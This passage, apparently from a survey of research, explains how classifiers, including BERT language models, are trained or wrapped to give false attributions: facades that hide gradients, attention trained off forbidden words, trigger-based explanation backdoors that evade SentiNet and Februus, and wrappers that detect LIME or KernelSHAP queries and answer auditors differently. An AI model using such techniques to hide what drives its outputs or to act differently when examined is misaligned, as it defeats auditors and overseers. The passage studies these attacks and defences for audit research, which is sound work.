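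An experiment on toxic comments shows a penalty of this kind removing a dependence. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a classifier on about 96,000 Wikipedia comments and pulled the integrated gradients of words such as "gay" and "lesbian" towards zero. They then compared sentences that differ in one word:

| Sentence | Toxicity probability, ordinary training | With the penalty |
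|---|---|---|
| I am gay | 0.915 | 0.141 |
| I am straight | 0.085 | 0.144 |

Swapping the word changed the probability by 0.83 before training with the penalty and by 0.003 afterward. On template sentences, a measure of how unevenly false positives were spread across identity terms dropped from 2.77 to 0.01. Accuracy on the original comments rose from 95.5 to 95.8 percent.

Two differences may explain why this penalty removed the dependence instead of hiding it. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so a classifier can't satisfy the penalty merely by being flat at the input. The classifier also didn't need the identity words to classify accurately, so training could remove their influence without raising the loss.

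A penalty on the plain gradient leaves more room for hiding a feature's influence. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that, for a type of statistical regression, the output can vary with a feature even if its slope with respect to that feature is zero at every training point. The variation becomes small only if the model is very smooth. They saw the same effect in a small network trained on two features. Close to every training point, the network's decision boundary did not depend on the unwanted feature, but it curved in between. A strong penalty on large weights straightened the boundary.

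Several measurements can help tell whether a network hides a feature, no longer uses it, or has replaced it with correlated features (proxies).

| Measurement | Hidden but in use | No longer in use | Replaced by proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature on real records | Output changes | No change | No change |
| Compare outcomes between groups | Gap persists | Gap usually narrows | Gap can persist |
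| Compare accuracy with a network that never had the feature | Can be higher | No higher | No higher |

Group outcomes alone can't show whether a model uses the sensitive feature directly, because a gap between groups can persist through proxies. For example, Dimanov and colleagues point out that "husband" or "wife" in the marital-status field reveals gender.

Dimanov and colleagues' main evidence that the modified networks hide the sensitive feature is a comparison of accuracy. They trained other networks with the feature held constant and found that the modified networks were significantly more accurate, which suggests that the modified networks still used information from the feature. The difference grew with network depth. But the comparison is indirect, and they present it only as plots. The modified networks started from a trained network, and they do not say whether the comparison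 networks did too.

They also drew partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average output changes when the sensitive feature varies and the other features stay fixed. They conclude from these plots that retraining can change the model significantly with respect to that feature, but this would also be true if the network had partly stopped using it. An average can also hide dependence, because effects that help some women and harm others may cancel out.

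The attack's success against expected gradients, which Dimanov and colleagues present as a strength, is partly evidence that the attack removed gender's influence instead of hiding it. Gender's mean rank under expected gradients fell from 4.5 to 12.0. Flattening the slope at both values of gender, as in the cubic credit model described earlier, would not normally fool expected gradients, because its baselines include both men and women. The drop suggests that gender's real influence shrank relative to that of other features, though a rank can also fall because other scores grow.

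The retraining probably removed some of the networks' dependence on the sensitive feature and hid some of the rest. Switching the feature in each test record and measuring the share of predictions that change, both before and after retraining, would show how much of each happened. Dimanov and colleagues do not report this measurement.

### Merging a text classifier with a facade

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, avoid most of this ambiguity by leaving the original classifier intact. In preliminary experiments, penalising the gradients of text classifiers directly noticeably reduced accuracy, so they trained a second, smaller network, called a facade, and added its outputs to the classifier's.

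A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector $x_i$. Wang and colleagues score a token by gradient times input, computed on the loss and scaled so that the scores sum to one:

$$a_i=\frac{|\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal L\cdot x_i|}{\sum_j|\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal L\cdot x_j|}$$

They choose a set $A$ of tokens to receive the false attribution, either the first word or all stop words, such as "the" and "of". The facade $g$ then learns to minimise

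$$-1000\sum_{j\in A}a_j-H(g)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its predicted probabilities. The first term puts the facade's own attributions on the chosen tokens. The second is lowest when the facade gives every class the same probability and so has no influence on the decision.

For example, suppose the original classifier's logit for "positive" is 4 higher than its logit for "negative", and its attribution score for the word "delightful" is 1 before scaling. The facade adds only 0.01 to the difference between the logits, but its score for "the" is 10. The probability of "positive" stays at 0.98, while "the" receives 91 percent of the attribution.

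This is the low, steep ripple described earlier, applied to the differences between logits.

Wang and colleagues merge the two networks layer by layer, because an auditor with access to the code would easily notice if their outputs were simply added. They place the two weight matrices in opposite corners of a larger matrix and fill the rest with zeros, so that the networks run without interacting. They disguise this structure by shuffling the rows and columns and adding a little noise to the zeros. Preliminary tests suggested that the disguise did not affect the results, but Wang and colleagues did not study how easily an auditor could still detect the structure.

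The experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), finding answers in a passage (question answering), and telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies. The table shows how often a token in $A$ received the highest score, before and after merging. For question answering, accuracy is the share of exactly correct answers.

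| Task | False target | Accuracy (%) | Gradient (%) | Integrated gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | First word | 92.7 → 92.8 | 8.3 → 99.5 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Sentiment | Stop words | 92.7 → 92.2 | 13.9 → 97.2 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference | First word | 90.7 → 90.5 | 0.6 → 98.3 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Inference | Stop words | 90.7 → 90.4 | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering | First word | 77.0 → 77.0 | 0.5 → 49.0 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
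| Question answering | Stop words | 77.0 → 73.4 | 12.1 → 40.8 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Biographies | First word | 95.9 → 95.5 | 5.8 → 97.4 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Biographies | Stop words | 95.9 → 95.5 | 2.9 → 87.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

Fidelity was 99 percent for sentiment and 98 percent for inference, far higher than in the tabular experiments. The attack worked almost as often against SmoothGrad as against the plain gradient. It also worked on an LSTM, an older type of text network, where the first word ranked highest in 81 percent of reviews.

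Another test confirms that the highest-scoring words matter little. HotFlip, a method for attacking text classifiers, keeps replacing the highest-scoring token until the prediction changes. One replacement was enough for 31.7 percent of reviews with the original sentiment classifier. With the first-word facade, 31.4 percent needed two, because HotFlip usually replaced the first word first, which didn't change the prediction.

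Wang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients resists the manipulation because it is implementation invariant, meaning that it gives identical scores for models with identical outputs on every input, and the original and merged models make nearly the same predictions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient is also implementation invariant. A better explanation is that integrated gradients averages slopes along a path, which protects it against ripples. When the facade was tested alone on sentiment, the first word got the top integrated-gradients score in every review, but after merging, the facade's scores were evidently too small to outweigh the classifier's.

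This protection is incomplete. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the sentiment classifier to have small gradients and then merged it with the first-word facade, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8 percent of reviews. On natural language inference, the figure was 5.6 percent. A facade should not affect explainers that use only outputs, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. Wang and colleagues left open whether one model could fool every kind of explainer.

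The biography classifier was trained on data from which nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians had been removed to encourage gender bias. Merging it with a stop-word facade trained on film reviews cut the average gradient attribution to gender pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006, but the attribution under integrated gradients rose from 0.021 to 0.023. A provider could therefore reuse one facade for several classifiers, but it would not hide the pronouns from an auditor who uses integrated gradients.

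### Training attention away from forbidden words

Many text models contain attention layers, which give each token a weight $\alpha_i$ and pass on the weighted sum of the tokens' vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, so it is tempting to read them as attributions. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put almost no weight on a set $I$ of forbidden words by adding the term

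$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

to the loss. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ when forbidden words receive half the attention and $4.6\lambda$ when they receive 99 percent.

Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which a model needs the forbidden words to do well. One was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with pronouns forbidden. The researchers had used those pronouns to label the biographies. Another was to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, with the whole review forbidden. The others were to tell surgeons from physicians with gender words forbidden, and to predict graduate admissions from reference letters with the applicant's rank and percentile forbidden.

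The table compares BERT with a simple model that applies attention directly to word vectors, both with $\lambda=1$. In BERT, Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words to keep information about the forbidden words from leaking into the permitted ones.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without forbidden words (%) | Accuracy before → after penalty (%) | Attention on forbidden words (%) |
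|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Simple | 66.8 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.2 → 0.8 |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 → 99.9 | 80.8 → under 0.001 |
| Sentiment | Simple | 48.9 | 70.7 → 48.4 | 48.4 → 8.7 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.6 | 59.0 → under 0.001 |
| Occupation | Simple | 93.8 | 96.3 → 96.2 | 51.4 → 1.3 |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 13.9 → under 0.001 |
| Admissions | Simple | 74.2 | 77.5 → 76.9 | 2.3 → 0.1 |
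| Admissions | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 → 75.2 | 2.6 → under 0.01 |

This design distinguishes hiding a dependence from removing it much better than the tabular experiments do. BERT could not have identified gender with 99.9 percent accuracy without the pronouns, so it must still have used them. But on sentiment, the simple model's accuracy fell to the level it reached without the review, so the penalty did remove its dependence on the review. The evidence of hiding is weaker for occupation because the gender words add only two or three points of accuracy.

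In the simple model, each word contributes its attention weight times its vector. Pruthi and colleagues also found that the model evades the penalty by learning much longer vectors for forbidden words, which compensates for their small weights. A word with a hundredth of the attention and a vector a hundred times as long contributes the same amount. When they set the attention on pronouns to zero, the model's accuracy at identifying gender fell to about 50 percent.

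A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information from one word to the next, still identified gender correctly over 99 percent of the time after the same change. It had copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words before the attention layer. The low weights on the pronoun positions were therefore accurate about which positions the attention layer drew on, but misleading about which words the network depended on.

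Whether these manipulated attention weights count as false attributions depends on what attention is supposed to measure. Pruthi and colleagues quote a survey that treats inspecting attention as a way to understand a network's outcomes, and auditors have used attention on gender words as evidence of bias. Critics reply that a weight leaves out the length and direction of the vector it multiplies, and that after earlier layers this vector no longer represents a single word. In earlier work that Pruthi and colleagues discuss, researchers often had to set many of the largest weights to zero before a prediction changed. If attention is not an attribution, the trained models mislead only auditors who treat it as one.

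A compromise is to use attention for attribution only after calibrating it against the effect of removing tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) notes that averaging attention over a language model's attention heads (units that each compute their own weights) is unreliable. Its method instead learns how much to rely on each head from experiments that remove tokens, and it performs about as well as running many such removals.

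### Large language models

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment that retrained a large language model to falsify its token attributions, though such work may have appeared elsewhere. The demonstrations described here used BERT and smaller networks. Of the tasks Pruthi and colleagues tested, English–German translation with a small network was the closest to free text generation. With the stronger penalty, attention on the matching source words fell from 20.6 to 1.1 percent, but the translation score also fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

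Researchers use token attributions on large language models. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), for instance, applies integrated gradients to find which words in a prompt trigger a defensive response. A facade seems possible in principle for these models, since they share BERT's transformer design. But it would have to stay neutral across many thousands of possible next tokens, and its small errors could accumulate over a long answer.

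An experimenter would also have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary failure. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods that score how much each part of the supplied context contributed to an answer. All four gave unfaithful scores when the model had already learned the same information in training. To measure this, they built a data set that records whether each piece of knowledge came from the context or from training. A test of deliberate manipulation would need similar records to determine whether a passage scored low because of manipulation or because the model hadn't needed it.

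## Experiments in which the false attribution appears only on a trigger

Most of the models described so far mislead on any input an auditor picks, but a provider can make false attributions rare by using a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen pattern, called a trigger. In an ordinary backdoor, the trigger changes the prediction. For example, a classifier might read every traffic sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. Saliency maps often reveal such a backdoor by highlighting the trigger, because it determines the prediction. In *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023) trained image classifiers in which the trigger also controls the map.

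These experiments assume a provider who controls the whole training process and can later add the trigger to inputs. The victim may be a company that downloads or buys the model. The provider could instead falsify maps by perturbing each image separately, but that takes more computation than adding a trigger, which takes almost none. Noppel reports that perturbing ten images took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

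### Three combinations of prediction and map

The trigger can change the attribution map, the prediction or both. Noppel's dissertation renames the three variants from the 2023 paper, but other papers still use the older names.

| Variant | Older name | Prediction on a triggered input | Map on a triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Fooling | Stays the same | Changes to one the provider chose |
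| Dual | Red herring | Changes to a class the provider chose | Changes to one the provider chose |
| Explanation-preserving | Full disguise | Changes to a class the provider chose | Stays as it was without the trigger |

In the explanation-preserving variant, the map is false because it stays the same when the trigger changes the prediction. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture of a dog and the map highlights the dog's head. With the trigger in the corner, the classifier outputs "automobile", but the map still highlights the head and not the trigger. A person looking at the picture would see that the label is wrong but could not tell why from the map.

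### Training on clean and triggered inputs

Noppel and colleagues start from a trained network and fine-tune it on ordinary images mixed with triggered ones. For each image $x$ they minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_C(x)+\lambda\,d\big(\phi_w(x),\,r_x\big)$$

where $\mathcal L_C$ is the classification loss, $\phi_w(x)$ is the network's current map and $d$ measures its distance from a target map $r_x$. For clean images, the target is the original network's map, so training preserves the truthful maps as well as the predictions. For triggered images, the provider sets the label and the target map to suit the variant.

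As with any explanation loss, training has to differentiate the map. Many maps already contain gradients, so this requires second derivatives of the network, which rectified linear units (ReLUs) make difficult. A ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Training can still change a gradient map by rescaling the signals that pass through active units, but the training gradient does not reflect that a slightly larger change would switch a unit on or off. A unit's bias affects the gradient of a logit only through this switching, so the explanation loss gives the bias no gradient.

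Noppel and colleagues therefore replace ReLU during fine-tuning with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big)$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is positive everywhere. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to ReLU. The researchers put the ReLUs back before measuring any results, so the false maps do not depend on the substitute.

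### Photo filters and moiré patterns as triggers

The variant that leaves predictions unchanged predates the 2023 paper. Viering and colleagues had built a sticker-triggered version by hand, and Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, produced one by training. Fang and Choromanska used triggers that look like ordinary features of digital pictures. For a data set of 200 bird species, the trigger was a popular photo filter. For chest X-rays, it was a moiré pattern, the faint stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen, so a clinician could set it off by accident.

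One of their attacks moved the saliency to the edge of the image. The table gives the percentage of triggered images whose map they counted as false. VisualBackProp is an explainer that combines a network's feature maps without using gradients.

| Explainer | VGG19, birds | ResNet50, birds | DenseNet121, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 99.5 | 99.8 | 83.7 |
| Gradient | 79.1 | 43.5 | 75.0 |
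| VisualBackProp | 99.7 | 99.9 | 94.0 |

Fang and Choromanska set a separate threshold for each network and explainer after looking at the results, so small differences between these figures mean little. In every case, at least 90 percent of clean images kept a correct map. The effect on accuracy varied. ResNet50's accuracy went from 81.7 percent on clean images to 82.3 percent when they attacked Grad-CAM, while VGG19's fell from 80.6 to 73.3 percent when they attacked the gradient.

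Fang and Choromanska also give an example in which the false attribution makes a model look biased. They trained a small network to predict credit card defaults, and on ordinary records the gradient ranked credit balance and payment history highest. When a record had education and marital status marked as unknown, which was the trigger, the gradient ranked sex highest. They say that this induces bias in the model, but they report no test of its decisions, and a higher gradient score alone does not show that the network now treats men and women differently.

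### Results for the three variants

Noppel and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network that was 91.9 percent accurate before manipulation. The trigger was a square covering 1.6 percent of the image. They attacked the gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by relevance scores like those of LRP. In the table, the chosen map for the first two variants is a picture of a square.

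| Variant | Explainer | Accuracy, clean images | Triggered images | Map distance, clean | Map distance, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Gradient | 91.7% | 81.6% correct | 0.603 | 0.120 |
| Prediction-preserving | Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 89.3% correct | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| Prediction-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 88.8% correct | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Dual | Gradient | 91.7% | 100% in chosen class | 0.502 | 0.031 |
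| Dual | Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 100% in chosen class | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Dual | Relevance-CAM | 91.7% | 100% in chosen class | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Explanation-preserving | Gradient | 91.6% | 100% in chosen class | 0.393 | 0.612 |
| Explanation-preserving | Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 99.9% in chosen class | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Explanation-preserving | Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 99.8% in chosen class | 0.082 | 0.121 |

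The distances are mean squared differences from the target map. Because Noppel and colleagues scale the maps to mean zero and variance one, two unrelated maps would have a distance of about 2, and a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. By this measure, the clean maps from Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM hardly changed. The clean gradient maps changed noticeably, so an auditor who had the original network for comparison might see a difference.

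The maps are almost certainly false for the dual and explanation-preserving variants. Adding the trigger moves almost every image into the chosen class, so the trigger must matter a great deal, whatever the map shows. The evidence is less clear for the prediction-preserving variant with the gradient, because accuracy falls by about ten points when the trigger is present.

Experiments on German traffic signs gave similar results. The original network was 98.4 percent accurate, and the backdoored ones were 95.9 to 98.5 percent accurate on clean images. The triggers meant to change the class did so at least 99.9 percent of the time.

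A single network could also respond to four triggers, each with its own false map. One version of this attack evidently failed, although Noppel and colleagues describe the attack as nearly flawless. When they trained for structural similarity instead of squared distance, the triggered gradient maps had a similarity of about zero to their targets. The same happened in the single-trigger test on traffic signs.

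A square on every triggered image would look suspicious, so they also tried a fixed blurry pattern, which might persuade an analyst that the explainer had failed. The Grad-CAM maps matched this pattern almost exactly. Another target was the original map with high and low scores reversed. The reversed map may be partly accurate, since it shifts high scores from the object to the background, where the trigger usually is.

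The provider has to choose most of these false maps during training. Noppel's dissertation describes a composite attack that avoids this limit. The trigger changes the prediction, and a separate perturbation of each image produces a map suited to that image. The attack therefore requires computation for each image, unlike a trigger that works on every image without it.

### Defences that search saliency maps for triggers

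Because ordinary backdoors show up in saliency maps, some defences use the maps to find triggers automatically. SentiNet cuts out the regions that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes them onto clean images. If a pasted region keeps changing the predictions, it is probably a trigger. Februus removes the highlighted region from every image and fills the gap with generated content.

Noppel and colleagues tested both defences on an ordinary backdoor and on their explanation-preserving one. With the ordinary backdoor, the region SentiNet cut out had an overlap of 0.71 with the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier using SentiNet's measurements correctly distinguished triggered images from clean ones 99 percent of the time. With the explanation-preserving backdoor, the overlap was at most 0.01, and the same classifier was right 61 to 65 percent of the time, which is little better than guessing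 because the test had only 80 data points.

Februus cut the success rate of the ordinary backdoor from 100 to 6.3 percent, but the explanation-preserving one still succeeded at least 99.9 percent of the time. The comparison is convincing because both defences worked as intended on the ordinary backdoor but failed when the protected model produced false versions of the maps they relied on. Noppel credits Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov with an earlier backdoor, from 2021, that evaded SentiNet in a similar way.

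### Malware that looks harmless

Noppel and colleagues also attacked a malware detector trained on Drebin, a collection of Android apps described by features such as permissions and network addresses. They used an extended version with 129,728 apps, about a tenth of them malicious, and tested the detector on apps newer than those it was trained on. The trigger was a set of web addresses, which someone can add to an app without changing what it does.

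The malware experiment used the dual variant because keeping the original explanation would show an analyst the verdict "harmless" next to a list of suspicious features, which would make no sense. On triggered malware, the detector instead had to give the verdict "harmless" and list the ten features most common in harmless apps.

The modified detector classified all triggered malware as harmless, and its ten highest-scoring features matched the chosen list almost perfectly (99.9 percent). The same addresses had no noticeable effect on the original detector. But every triggered app gets the same ten features, and an analyst who examined several of these apps might notice the repetition.

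On clean apps, about 88 percent of the ten highest-scoring features stayed the same. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely moved, from 0.679 to 0.672, but its two components changed more. Precision, the share of flagged apps that are really malicious, fell from 66 to 57 percent, while recall, the share of malware flagged, rose from 70 to 81 percent. These figures imply that the backdoored detector flagged about a third more apps. Noppel and colleagues say that the backdoored detectors favour the harmless class, but the figures for clean apps indicate a shift towards the malicious class.

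### Clean inputs and truthful maps

When a model is constantly manipulated, like those of Heo and colleagues, an auditor sees false maps on her own test images and can check them by removing pixels. A backdoored model produces roughly truthful maps for those images, and removing pixels would confirm them. The deception affects far fewer inputs but is much harder for her to detect. Noppel therefore recommends collecting suspicious inputs while a model is in use and regularly rechecking the model on them, since a backdoor may be detectable only once someone triggers it.

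For the same reason, a backdoor would help the lender little. An auditor who chose her own applications would see gender's true score on nearly all of them. The lender would do better to reverse the trigger's role, as Fang and Choromanska did in another experiment. Their networks gave false maps for ordinary images and correct maps only for images with the trigger. Between 45 and nearly 100 percent of ordinary images got a false map, depending mostly on the explainer. The lender's engineers could use the trigger to get accurate attributions, but the auditor would again have false attributions to examine.

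### Countermeasures

Many tools for finding ordinary backdoors look for patterns that change the predicted class, so they have little to detect when a backdoor leaves the prediction unchanged. Neural Cleanse, one such tool, flagged none of the backdoored models Fang and Choromanska tested it on. Pruning the least active neurons did not reliably remove the false maps either.

Fang and Choromanska also count image denoising among the ineffective defences, but it partly worked in their own experiments. On X-rays, denoising cut the share of triggered images with saliency at the edge from 83.7 to 17.5 percent for Grad-CAM and from 94.0 to 15.7 percent for VisualBackProp, while slightly reducing the quality of the diagnoses. It worked less well against the attack that only suppressed the highest scores, and it could not remove the photo filter from the bird pictures.

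Noppel and colleagues tried to disable the trigger by adding noise. Accuracy on clean images started to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the trigger kept its full effect up to about 2.5.

Noppel and colleagues trained networks to falsify Grad-CAM maps. The attack also partly worked on Relevance-CAM, but the networks' gradient maps were still unrelated to the target. The researchers then trained one network against all three explainers. On triggered images, its maps were within 0.16 of the target for each explainer, but its accuracy was only 80 percent.

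SmoothGrad offered little protection. In the dual variant, using it in place of the plain gradient moved the triggered maps only 0.112 further from their target. When Noppel and colleagues trained against SmoothGrad, the distance fell to 0.011, with about 90 percent accuracy on clean images. So the resistance Heo and colleagues found does not hold, at least on small images, against a provider who expects SmoothGrad.

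In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) propose changing the network after receiving it. They target batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel using stored averages and a learned scale and shift. They compared attacked networks with the originals and found that the learned scale and shift help to carry the backdoor. They replace the layer with one that has no learned values and computes its averages from the images being processed. This requires no retraining, and they report that it cut the attacks' success rate by about 99 percent and the error in the maps by 91 percent.

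Noppel points out that the defence changes the architecture and that nobody has tested it against a provider who expects it. Such a provider might store the backdoor elsewhere, since Kadir and colleagues found that networks without batch normalisation are also vulnerable.

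## Experiments that wrap a classifier to deceive LIME and KernelSHAP

To deceive LIME or KernelSHAP, which rely only on a model's outputs, a provider has to change the model's answers to their queries while leaving its answers to real applications unchanged. Slack and colleagues did this with a scaffolding that works like a backdoor, which the auditor's own software triggers by sending artificial-looking queries. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares it to the diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test.

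### The parts of a scaffolding

A scaffolding has three parts. The biased model $f$ makes the decisions the provider wants, the innocuous model $\psi$ makes decisions that look harmless, and the query detector judges whether an input is real. The wrapped model $e$ joins them with one rule:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if it judges } x \text{ to be artificial}\end{cases}$$

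To train the detector, the provider takes a sample of real records and makes altered copies the way the explainer would. The provider labels the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", except for any copy that happens to match a real record, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, in this case 100 decision trees that vote on the label. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) later built the same kind of wrapper with XGBoost, another tree-based method.

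For LIME, Slack and colleagues made the copies by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature. For KernelSHAP, they replaced a random subset of each record's features with values from a background of ten cluster centres, each the average of a group of similar records.

The provider can use any classifier as the biased model without retraining it, but has to anticipate how the explainer alters records.

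### Why an explainer's queries stand out

LIME's noise is easy to spot because it turns whole numbers into fractions. If the data code race as 0 or 1, a noisy copy might have a race of 0.37, and a defendant with two earlier offences might have 2.6 in the copy. A check for whole numbers would catch almost every such copy.

The noise also breaks relations between features, because each feature gets separate noise. In Communities and Crime, a data set on 1,994 US communities, many of the 100 or so features are shares of the same population, such as the white share and the Asian share. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that such shares must add up to 1. The shares almost never do after independent noise is added. The detector can recognize a copy from a single broken relation, so detection is easier in a table with many related features.

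KernelSHAP's queries are harder to recognise because it replaces features with values from the background, and each value may be ordinary on its own. A query is recognisable when it combines values that cannot occur together, such as an age of nineteen and thirty years in the same job. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows the same problem in images, where a splice of two handwritten digits need not look like any digit. The cluster centres may also not be valid records. However, if KernelSHAP replaces only a feature that is unrelated to the others, the result looks like a real record.

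Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, rebuilt the attack to test a method of exposing it, and measured how well the attack's detector told real records from artificial ones. They averaged its accuracy on the two kinds of record, so guessing would score 50 percent. Detectors for LIME scored 99 percent on all three data sets. Detectors for KernelSHAP scored 82 percent on COMPAS, 71 percent on German Credit and 85 percent on Communities and Crime.

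*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that even a model that wasn't built to deceive can match the ground truth on all real data and still have drastically different Shapley values from it. An attacker who wraps a classifier in a scaffolding exploits this gap deliberately.

### A KernelSHAP example with three features

Suppose each record has three binary features. The first, $r$, is race. The second, $t$, always equals $r$ in real data, and the third, $u$, is unrelated to either. The biased model returns $r$ and the innocuous model returns $u$, which makes $u$ a decoy.

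KernelSHAP explains the decision on a person with the record $(1,1,1)$, using a single background record, $(0,0,0)$. The table gives the outputs of the biased model alone and of two wrapped versions for both records and every mixture of them. One wrapped version has a weak detector that catches only mixtures in which $r$ and $t$ differ, and the other has one that catches every mixture.

| Features from the person | Input $(r,t,u)$ | No wrapper | Only $r\neq t$ detected | All mixtures detected |
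|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ | (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $t$ | (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $r,t$ | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $r,u$ | (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t,u$ | (0,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three features, the Shapley formula for race becomes

$$\phi_r=\tfrac13\big[v(r)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(r,t)-v(t)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(r,u)-v(u)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(r,t,u)-v(t,u)\big]$$

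Without the wrapper, every bracket is 1, so race scores 1 and the other features score 0. With the weak detector, only the two middle brackets are 1, so race and the other two features each score 1/3. Neither model uses $t$, but it still gets a nonzero score because changing it can trigger the detector. When the detector flags every mixture, all four brackets are 0, so race scores 0 and the decoy scores 1.

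The last case is an ideal that no provider could reach with these three features, because the mixture $(1,1,0)$ satisfies $r=t$ and so could be a real person's record. A detector that classified it as artificial would send that person to the innocuous model, which would base its decision on $u$ instead of race.

However, more features help the provider. Suppose there are seven features. Six of them, including race, always equal one another, and the seventh, the decoy, is unrelated to them. A detector that catches only broken relations now misses just two mixtures, the one that replaces the decoy alone and the one that replaces the other six features. By the same formula, race's score drops from 1/3 to 1/21, or about 0.05, and the decoy's rises to 0.71.

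### How additivity can expose race

KernelSHAP's scores must add up to a total set by the model's real prediction for the person, which the provider cannot falsify because it is the decision. If the innocuous model would have decided differently, its scores add up to the wrong total, so the scores KernelSHAP reports must differ from them.

This happens for a person with the record $(1,1,0)$ and the background record $(0,0,1)$, even if the detector catches every mixture:

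| Features from the person | Input $(r,t,u)$ | Answering model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0,1) | Biased | 0 |
| $r$ | (1,0,1) | Innocuous | 1 |
| $t$ | (0,1,1) | Innocuous | 1 |
| $u$ | (0,0,0) | Innocuous | 0 |
| $r,t$ | (1,1,1) | Innocuous | 1 |
| $r,u$ | (1,0,0) | Innocuous | 0 |
| $t,u$ | (0,1,0) | Innocuous | 0 |
| All | (1,1,0) | Biased | 1 |

The first and last brackets in the formula are now 1 and the middle two are 0, so race scores 2/3. The feature $t$ also scores 2/3, and the decoy scores −1/3. The scores must sum to 1, and do, because the real prediction is 1 and the background prediction is 0. The innocuous model alone would have given the decoy −1 and the other features 0.

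The general rule follows from reading the Shapley value as an average over orders of arrival. With full detection, the biased model answers only at the start, when no feature has arrived, and at the end, when all have. Each of the $d$ features comes first in $1/d$ of the orders and last in $1/d$ of them, so all features share the mismatch equally. For a person $x$ and a background record $x'$,

$$\phi_i(e)=\phi_i(\psi)+\frac1d\Big(\big[f(x)-\psi(x)\big]-\big[f(x')-\psi(x')\big]\Big)$$

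In the example, the first difference is 1 and the second is −1, so every feature gains 2/3. For the earlier person, both differences were 0 and race could receive an attribution of 0. If the background record is a cluster centre that the detector classifies as artificial, the innocuous model makes the prediction there too, so the second difference is 0 and race would score 1/3 in the example.

So additivity prevents race from scoring zero for some people, but it gives race the same extra amount as every other feature, and that amount shrinks as the number of features grows. An auditor who treats any substantial score for race as a warning would notice the score in the example, but in a table with 50 features, the extra amount would be at most 0.04.

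LIME has no such requirement. The person's own record is one of thousands of points in its regression, so the fitted line can miss the real prediction. For one COMPAS defendant, the wrapper changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and the decoy's from 0.0 to 0.42. In a KernelSHAP example from the same data, the score for race became much smaller but did not fall to zero.

### Results on three data sets

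Slack and colleagues tested the scaffolding on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, using 90 percent of each data set for training and 10 percent for testing. The biased models used gender for German Credit and race for the other two. In Communities and Crime, race meant the white share of a community's population. Carmichael and Scheirer describe the rule as predicting "low crime" for a community with an above-average white share and "high crime" for any other.

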